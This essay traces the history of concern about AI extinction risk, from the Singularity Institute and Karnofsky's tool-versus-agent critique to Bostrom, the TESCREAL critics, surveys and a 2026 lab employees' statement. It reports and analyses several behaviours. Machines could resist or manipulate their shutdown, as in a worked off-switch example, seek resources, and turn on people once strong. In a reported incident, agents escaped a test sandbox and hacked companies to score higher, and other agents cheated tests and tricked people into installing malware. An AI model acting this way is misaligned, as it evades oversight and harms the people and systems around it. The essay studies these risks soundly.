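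The weakest forecast was probably the speed of the explosion, because the paper admitted that improvements might become harder as the easy ones ran out and that the rate was hard to estimate. The paper was even more cautious about timing. In the web version, MIRI says that it does not forecast any particular time for such an AI.

The moral premises are much less controversial. Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be a catastrophe, and the authors did not estimate how many future lives it would prevent. They came closest to an expected value argument when they said that the high stakes and uncertain dates justified preparing for AI within decades. They recommended Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks and Matheny's paper on the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction, but did not cite *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's utilitarian case for reducing existential risk.

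They had not necessarily rejected it. Carl Shulman, a co-author, belonged to a circle that had recommended Bostrom's argument to a charity researcher in New York three years earlier. The institute's supporters evidently knew both arguments and chose the one that needed less philosophy when writing for the public.

### The first effective altruists

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find the charities that do the most good with each donation. Effective altruism grew largely out of such work on poverty. In 2009 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can with William MacAskill, and its members pledged at least a tenth of their income to fight poverty in developing countries. In 2011 the people running it and 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, chose the name Centre for Effective Altruism for an umbrella organisation. These groups' early comparisons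 mostly counted the lives of poor people who were already alive.

The concern about AI came from a different group. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky described meeting them. People including Shulman and Michael Vassar, later the Singularity Institute's president, told him that reducing existential risk was the most promising way to do good and that AI was a particularly important part of it. Karnofsky called them "pre-effective-altruists", because the name did not yet exist and altruism did not seem to be their main concern. They wrote mostly about rationality.

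Karnofsky enjoyed their company and accepted much of the forecast. He thought extremely powerful AI was possible in principle and saw no particular reason to assume it would be friendly. But the moral argument did not persuade him. He thought *Astronomical Waste* drew a very unusual conclusion from simple logic without deep investigation. When he tried such arguments on friends, they generally responded that the arguments seemed "crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

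He doubted the institute's ideas mainly because they lacked expert support. He felt unqualified to judge them himself, and he assumed that if relevant experts weren't endorsing them, there were probably strong objections he had not heard.

A June 2010 GiveWell post supports his recollection. In it, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

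The two groups began to mix at about the same time. In mid-2010 a *LessWrong* contributor made the case for giving generously and effectively, and later that year the site held a contest for the best article on efficient charity. By 2011 Karnofsky was getting more questions about donating to the institute. He also discussed the institute at length with one of its supporters, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In their published exchange (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011), Tallinn said he wanted more research on safety tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if its behaviour departed from what people expected. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could usefully do such work so far in advance.

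### Karnofsky's critique, 2012

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained on *LessWrong* why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute. His post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made three main objections to the institute's argument, all about how AI would work.

Karnofsky's first objection was that even a "Friendly" AI would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute switched on its AI, even with a proof of safety checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people. The proof might contain a mistake, the definition of safety might be wrong, or the AI might misunderstand the world. He thought that complex plans usually fail when people cannot test them and learn from the results.

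He then argued that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it. An "agent" would calculate the best action and carry it out. Since nearly all existing software could work as a tool, he expected advanced AI to do so too. People could then inspect its reasoning and experiment before they allowed it to act.

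Finally, he thought that the institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to general AI. He expected specialised programs to keep improving until they had changed the world so much that earlier theories of Friendliness would be useless. He compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed, and thought it over 90 per cent likely that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be unimportant.

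Karnofsky also mentioned doubts about whether advanced AI was near, how powerful it would be, and whether it would attack people instead of negotiating with them. But he said he would have found the institute's case strong if these had been the only objections. He already accepted that human extinction was worth preventing, and he called existential risk a relatively promising cause for philanthropy.

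His criticisms of the organisation were harsher. It had few impressive endorsements or achievements, and its staff seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

### "But if there's even a chance"

Supporters often told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because its goal was so important. He thought this argument was a form of Pascal's Mugging. He had argued in 2011 that people should not take expected value estimates literally when the evidence behind them is poor.

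A simple model shows why. Suppose that most projects do about as much good as the average, give or take one unit. Somebody estimates that a certain project does *X* units more than average, with a margin of error as large as *X*. Weighing this claim against what we know about other projects gives a corrected estimate of *X* ÷ (1 + *X*²). Above 1 unit, the larger the claim, the less extra good a donor should expect from the project. A claim of 1 unit becomes 0.5, a claim of 10 becomes about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 becomes 0.001.

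The model assumes that enormously successful projects are extremely rare. If a few do millions of times more good than the average, a donor should discount large claims less. Better evidence also reduces the discount, because it shrinks the margin of error.

Karnofsky noted that the institute's leaders, Yudkowsky and Vassar, also rejected the argument from tiny chances. All three therefore agreed that the case for the institute's work needed a substantial probability of success, and they disagreed mostly about AI and the institute's competence.

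### The replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read the critique before publication. He said Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about the organisation's past competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in the institute's writing. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the institute was going through comprehensive changes.

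Yudkowsky defended the technical argument. He had written earlier that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think and what to find out. In his 2012 reply he argued that a tool giving advice about something complicated must pick out the consequences its users care about, since it can't list them all. Building the tool would therefore require much of the understanding of human values that Karnofsky hoped to do without. This is a good objection to relying on tools for very ambitious tasks, but it is less persuasive for tasks whose results people can easily check, such as finding a route.

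They returned to the subject in January 2014. The transcript, *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky*, is the clearest record of how much of their disagreement was moral. Karnofsky described the claim that the future could contain an enormous number of lives, each nearly as valuable as a life saved today. He called the number guesswork and the ethics very debatable, then accepted both for the sake of argument.

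Yudkowsky valued creating a life less than saving one, but by less than a factor of ten. If 10^16 people might live in the future, they would therefore count for at least as much as 10^15 existing people, far more than are alive now. He said that people worried about existential risk used the term to mean astronomical waste, or anything that stops humanity from colonising the galaxy. By 2014, this moral calculation was part of how he described the problem.

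They disagreed even after granting the moral premise. Karnofsky thought that any catastrophe of unprecedented size might permanently change humanity's course, so he saw little point in separating existential risks from other global disasters. Yudkowsky replied that a threat with a 90 per cent chance of ending humanity's future matters 90 times as much as one with a 1 per cent chance. He also expected the greatest dangers to come from something with no precedent, such as self-improving AI, while Karnofsky was mainly concerned with keeping ordinary progress going.

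### *Superintelligence*, 2014

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* that summer. Like Yudkowsky after 2002, he held that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. He also argued that some intermediate aims are useful for nearly every goal. A machine with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of proving theorems would both benefit from staying switched on, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources.

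These claims do not show that a machine would succeed in taking over, so Bostrom also needed to forecast that the first superintelligence might get so far ahead of its rivals that nobody could stop it. He warned that a machine might cooperate while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong, as the institute had suggested in 2010. He also argued that a software tool that searches powerfully enough for solutions might find ones its makers had not imagined and would not want.

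He put the sum over future lives in a boxed passage, where he estimated that the resources humanity could reach might support at least 10^58 simulated human lives. The argument that a superintelligence might kill everyone doesn't depend on this passage, which only adds a reason to rank that danger above all others.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky skimmed the book before its release and thought that its message was very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or condemn it. Instead, it attracted a lot of positive attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that aligning machines' values with people's was a problem. Karnofsky read other researchers' criticisms and did not find them compelling. None of the critics used his distinction between tools and agents.

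He had already begun to doubt his explanation for the experts' silence. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI, he came to think that many weren't interested in these risks, or feared looking foolish, and had no concrete reason to dismiss them. In early 2014 he and his colleagues began a brief investigation of the subject. In January 2015, reports from a conference on AI safety strengthened his new view, though he did not think the open letter that followed clearly endorsed Bostrom's arguments.

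Suppose Karnofsky first thought there was an 80 per cent chance that experts had strong counterarguments. Suppose also that the chance of none appearing during a public controversy was 10 per cent if experts had them and 90 per cent if they did not. When none appeared, his estimate should have fallen to about 31 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but by the same reasoning he could reasonably change his mind without hearing a new argument for the danger.

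His 2012 objections also weakened because of technical developments and because, in 2015, he significantly changed his mind about how soon AI might transform society. As he learned more about deep learning, in which large networks learn from data, he saw that people might find it very hard to follow an AI's reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools.

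He also became more confident in the people making the argument. In his Open Philanthropy account, he wrote that key staff at the institute and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford generally tried to show that the important scenarios were fairly likely, sometimes meaning a probability of at least 1 or 10 per cent, and did not rely on infinitesimal probabilities. He cited a conversation published in January 2014 as one that had changed his mind about this, and he was particularly impressed by Shulman's reasoning.

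Open Philanthropy grew out of a GiveWell project and distributed money for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2015 it decided to help fund an AI safety research programme run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had organised the January conference and had received $10 million from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy then commissioned Daniel Dewey to survey the field. In 2016 Karnofsky argued that AI risk was an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy, and on 6 September he summarised how his views had changed in an essay, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. The organisation is now called Coefficient Giving, and Karnofsky left it in 2024.

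In his account, he gives most of the credit to forecasts, technical developments and the reaction of experts, and he does not list a new belief about the value of future people among his reasons. He was explaining a funding decision to the public, so he may have preferred reasons that outsiders would accept, but the documents from 2010 and 2012 show the same doubts about evidence and expertise. Bostrom's moral argument helped draw him into conversation with this community in 2007 but did not persuade him to fund the work.

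The moral argument carried more weight with some other early effective altruists. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in his 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, that our actions matter most for their effect on the very long run. He worked at Bostrom's institute and then joined Open Philanthropy, where he led its grants to the effective altruism community. He was also Karnofsky's housemate. Karnofsky acknowledged that a changing social circle had influenced his views, though he thought the influence was relatively minor.

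## Rival accounts of the origin, and the reasons people give today

Scholars and critics explain the origin of the concern differently, partly because they study different things. The historian of political thought Apolline Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, studied transhumanist plans for cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence, mostly in American sources from the 1960s onwards. Her title comes from the essay Yudkowsky put online in 1996.

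She found three pictures of the future where critics often see only one. In the "Promethean" picture, individuals are free to remake themselves without limit. In the "spontaneous" picture, markets organise knowledge, and in the "scalar" one, people use reason to add up individual interests over the long term. She thinks all three grew out of attempts to rebuild liberalism after the Second World War, and that they partly conflict.

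More's *Extropian Principles*, with its headings on self-transformation and spontaneous order, fits the first two pictures, and Bostrom's 2003 calculation fits the third. So adding up lives was one strand of transhumanism among several, and the Extropians did not include it in their official statement.

In a companion essay, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Taillandier distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative versions of transhumanism. The ideas she describes include revolutionary change, gradual improvement through the ethical use of technology, and the reduction of existential risk to preserve intelligence and civilisation. The word "conservative" suits an ethic whose main rule is to avoid losing everything, even though the people it describes hoped to upload their minds. It suits Bostrom less well in one respect, because he also counted permanent technological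 stagnation as a disaster, whereas a conservative might be content with it.

Taillandier can help explain how transhumanists came to see danger in a technology they wanted. Her subject doesn't include Wiener, who was worried about machines in 1960 but had no interest in becoming posthuman.

### From speculation to a discipline

Burden et al. describe a history in which the arguments became more rigorous. In their account, people mostly speculated until about 2000, when Yudkowsky and Bostrom began to use decision theory and probability. After 2014, the success of deep learning and the attention given to *Superintelligence* brought in money, researchers and experiments.

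One of their examples concerns the off switch. Good had argued in 1970 that an ultraintelligent machine could manipulate the people who might turn it off. Later researchers asked whether designers could give a machine goals that would make it leave the switch alone, and found that no simple reward for shutdown works. Suppose that a machine expects 10 units of value from finishing its task:

- If shutdown is worth 3 units to the machine, it will stop people from pressing the button.
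- If shutdown is worth 15, it will behave badly enough to make them press it.
- If shutdown is worth exactly 10, the machine has a reason to take wild risks. A gamble with an even chance of 20 or nothing is worth 10 by itself, but it is worth 15 if the machine can get itself switched off whenever it loses.

Anybody can check this reasoning without sharing the researchers' ethics. But it assumes that the machine maximises expected value, and Burden et al. point out that humans don't behave this way and future machines may not either.

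Burden et al. also record early scepticism from someone who studied extinction. Martin Rees, an astronomer who wrote a book on whether civilisation would survive the century, placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture. Burden et al. call his scepticism perfectly reasonable, since nobody then had a formal framework or observations to support such large claims.

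Better reasoning tools did not by themselves make people more cautious, which weakens this account. In 2000, Yudkowsky used expected value reasoning to argue for building superhuman AI as fast as possible. He changed his forecast two years later, more because of a failed science fiction story than because of mathematics.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives a shorter history, in which AI safety originates with philosophers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky and becomes a technical agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That agenda included systems that score well in unintended ways, cause side effects, or fail in conditions unlike their training. The account is fair as a history of the organised field, but Wiener had already described the first of these problems when he imagined a machine that wins a war game on points and destroys the country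 it serves.

### The TESCREAL account

Émile Torres, a longtermist turned critic, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru offer a much more hostile history. They coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023. According to *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, it stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is a set of ideas about humanity's destiny in space that Goertzel later took up.

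Gebru and Torres argued in the journal *First Monday* in 2024 that the values behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They think racism, ableism and other attitudes that drove the eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say its members talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability for harming marginalised groups and centralising power.

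Good evidence supports parts of this account. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included a short section on "dysgenic" pressures, the old eugenic fear that less intelligent people have more children, though he thought other developments would overtake the problem long before it mattered. The careers of Yudkowsky and Bostrom also show the overlap in people.

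But Gebru and Torres are mainly explaining why people want to build AGI, not why people fear it. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the web page that introduces their paper, is about how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and what motivates the drive to build it. The Singularity Institute's early history supports their account of that drive, since the institute began as a project to create superintelligence. The fear has other sources. Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good all warned about machines before the Extropian list existed, and GiveWell's founders came to effective altruism through charity for poor people.

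Ozy Brennan points out that not every member of a movement believes its shared premises. Globaia, which publishes a simplified guide to the paper, partly agrees, noting that not everyone associated with these ideologies believes everything in them, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

The paper's recommendation is close to that of some people it criticises. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols, instead of trying to build an all-knowing system. Yudkowsky also opposes building superintelligence, but he fears what the machine would do, while Gebru and Torres are mainly concerned about what its builders are already doing.

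### Critics in 2025 and 2026

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated systems. They take long-term risks from AI seriously and accept that future people matter. But they object to the arithmetic, because it lets even a 1 per cent chance of affecting virtually infinite future generations outweigh any harm to people now, including violations of their rights. They add that the probabilities come from expert opinion about something that has never happened, rather than from repeated trials, as with coin tosses.

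This is a strong objection to arguments that rely on tiny probabilities, but 1 per cent is too large to illustrate it well, because at those odds the risk to people now alive is reason enough to act. The complaint about the source of the estimate still applies, since nobody knows whether 1 per cent is the right figure.

Loi and colleagues also argue that longtermists neglect dangers with complicated causes. Human rights violations could weaken democracies, weak democracies could fail to cooperate, and the world could then be unable to deal with a threat to civilisation. They think this is about as plausible as misaligned AI and gets far less attention, though they say the claim of bias needs empirical research.

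Their evidence is strongest on how the concern spread. They report that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that a fellowship it funded placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. Funding on this scale can make a concern much more influential, but it can't have started this one, which is more than a century older than the funder.

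In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) connects speculation about AI with science fiction, religious longing and commercial hype, and he thinks existential risk studies rest on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. The influence of science fiction is easy to document, because Vinge wrote it and Yudkowsky tried to write it.

Grba is less convincing on Bostrom's argument. He says it assumes that any intelligent actor will tend to dominate, as natural selection made animals do, and objects that software built for a fixed goal would not make domination its ultimate purpose. Bostrom needed neither assumption, because taking control is a useful step towards almost any goal. Grba's better objection is that Bostrom's definition of existential risk puts a nuclear holocaust in the same category as a fair and sustainable society that stops advancing technologically.

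For *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil searched two large databases for academic publications in September 2024, found 233 and narrowed them to 81 peer-reviewed papers. They found bold claims with little support, and authors who often described AI in human terms. Several authors defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or sentience, and one expected AI to develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality.

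These are fair criticisms of those papers, but the main arguments since Wiener, including Bostrom's, do not require a conscious machine. The selection also leaves out books and blogs, where Yudkowsky and Bostrom made much of their case, so a review of the selection can't settle whether that case is sound.

The authors also say that Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman, along with Bostrom and Toby Ord, "stem from the Longtermist movement". This category is too broad to explain historically why people fear AI, because it includes both people who want to slow AI down and people who want to remove every restriction on it. Loi and colleagues, who are also critics, describe Thiel as worried that technology is stagnating and that a world government might constrain it further, and they class Andreessen's manifesto as techno-optimism.

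### The reasons people give now

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, base their case on a forecast rather than a sum over future lives. Since they are the best-known advocates of the worry, this suggests that it does not depend on such a sum. They argue that engineers grow modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and do not choose what it will want. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for eating food rich in energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's wants to be just as far from what its training rewarded, and expect it to take the matter and energy that people need and use them for something else.

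The title refers to the death of everyone, including the reader. But Yudkowsky defended adding up lives in 2008, and his institute left that calculation out of its public case in 2010. His public statements are therefore only partial evidence of his motives.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said that he used to think machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or longer, and no longer thought so. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, has said that ChatGPT made him revise his own forecast, and that he began to worry about the future of his children and grandchild. Both men had known of the arguments about AI risk for years before they were alarmed.

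In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies gave their reasons for concern in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. These reasons combine Good's idea of an intelligence explosion with Vinge's argument about competition.

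akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the website made on the day the statement appeared, has 1,134 signatories and 70 personal comments. In the first 42 comments, nobody multiplies a probability by a number of future lives. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive" people must coordinate to slow the race. Patryk Grzelak of Anthropic did not think that developing technology should require "a leap of faith for our continued survival". Michael Tontchev of Meta compared a conflict with a rogue superintelligence to playing chess against one, which people would simply lose.

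Other signatories had different worries. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic listed jobs, democratic institutions and the environment. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines feared that a badly designed slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands. Klaudia Krawiecka of Meta came closest to longtermism when she wrote that "we owe future generations" a carefully introduced technology, though she was describing a duty to those generations rather than counting their lives.

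Signatories could have left out some of their reasons, and some have close ties to effective altruism. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic, who linked to an essay instead of giving his reasons, used to work at Open Philanthropy. Of the 1,134 signatories, 533 were Anthropic employees, and several of the company's early investors came from effective altruist circles. The statement therefore can't show what AI researchers would believe if effective altruism had never existed.

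In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the statement because it raised his hope that "we will manage to not die".

An actual incident gave some people a new reason for concern. A week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been a leading advocate of rapid development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that development might have to slow so society had time to prepare for new capabilities.

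State legislators responded to the same kind of evidence. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws cited agents that had cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. They wanted to protect the public and its digital infrastructure. Their concern doesn't depend on a view about people in the distant future, though the harm they described is much less than extinction.

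### Surveys of researchers

Public statements come from people who chose to speak, so surveys are a useful check. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 researchers who work on aligning AI with human intentions and about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. They recruited both groups mainly through *LessWrong* and the EA Forum, so the results are limited evidence about researchers with no connection to either site.

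Both groups cared a lot about compassion and little about tradition, but the effective altruists scored higher on compassion and the alignment researchers higher on liberty. The effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, and wrongly expected their fellow members to rank AI risk near the top. Only about a quarter of them agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus. If these answers are typical, many effective altruists don't hold the philosophy that critics use to explain their concern about AI.

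One reader suspected that the respondents were mostly junior. The team answered that about 80 per cent of the alignment researchers were funded for their work and that three-quarters had done it for more than a year. A more serious limitation is that the survey used a psychological questionnaire about moral attitudes, so its results don't show how many respondents were consequentialists. The team also didn't ask the effective altruists whether they feared AI for the sake of people alive today or for the long-term future.

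*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed safety researchers, academics and people in industry, reaching beyond those communities. Of the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent thought that safety work slows progress and wastes time. Most did not know the term "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's name for the way that some aims are useful for nearly every goal, but 51 per cent expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself.

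It also found that 57 per cent thought future AIs might deserve moral consideration, and that this belief had little connection with the respondents' other views. So at least one contested moral question seems to have little to do with how worried experts are. However, someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could still agree that it deserves concern.

### Does it matter where an idea came from?

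Explaining how people came to believe something does not show that it is false. Karl Pearson, who gave statistics its standard measure of correlation, was a committed eugenicist. Doctors who detest eugenics still use his formula because they can check that it works. Likewise, if a machine would resist shutdown under certain assumptions, that is true no matter who first noticed it. To refute the warnings about AI, a critic has to find a flaw in the forecast.

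The origin of an idea matters when people have to take it on trust. Most readers can't judge how soon superhuman AI might arrive or whether its makers could control it, so they can reasonably ask whether the experts who warn them would say the same thing if there were no danger.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real. If an expert has a 60 per cent chance of warning about a real danger and a 20 per cent chance of warning about a false one, the expert's warning should raise the reader's estimate to 25 per cent. If the expert instead belongs to a group whose members have a 90 per cent chance of warning in either case, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. This expert may still be right and may have good arguments, but their worry is not itself evidence.

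An advocate's ethics can affect how likely a disaster must seem before they warn about it. A person who counts 10^16 future lives might raise the alarm over a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, while a person who cares mainly about their own family would probably keep quiet until the chance seemed much higher. A warning alone from the first person is therefore weaker evidence that they think the disaster is likely, so it helps to ask for their probability and the reasons behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares make their estimate clear in their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

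Agreement is also weaker evidence when people have learned from one another. Vinge drew on Good, Yudkowsky took the idea of the Singularity from Vinge, and Bostrom's 2002 paper referred readers to Yudkowsky. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are stronger evidence, because both men understood the technology well enough to judge the technical premises for themselves, and because the warnings cast doubt on the value of their own life's work.

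A company that calls its product dangerously powerful may be advertising it, and rules that slow AI development could hurt small competitors more than large ones. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed the July statement but said he firmly opposed regulatory capture. Asking for the power to stop AI development is an odd way to advertise, though, and people who dismiss the danger often have money at stake too.

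The transhumanist background is a reason to doubt the forecast that superhuman machines are possible and will arrive soon, because people who hoped such machines would save them from death had a motive to believe it. They had no such motive to believe that the machines would kill them. Yudkowsky resisted that conclusion for years and, by his own account, gave up the project he had planned his life around when he accepted it.
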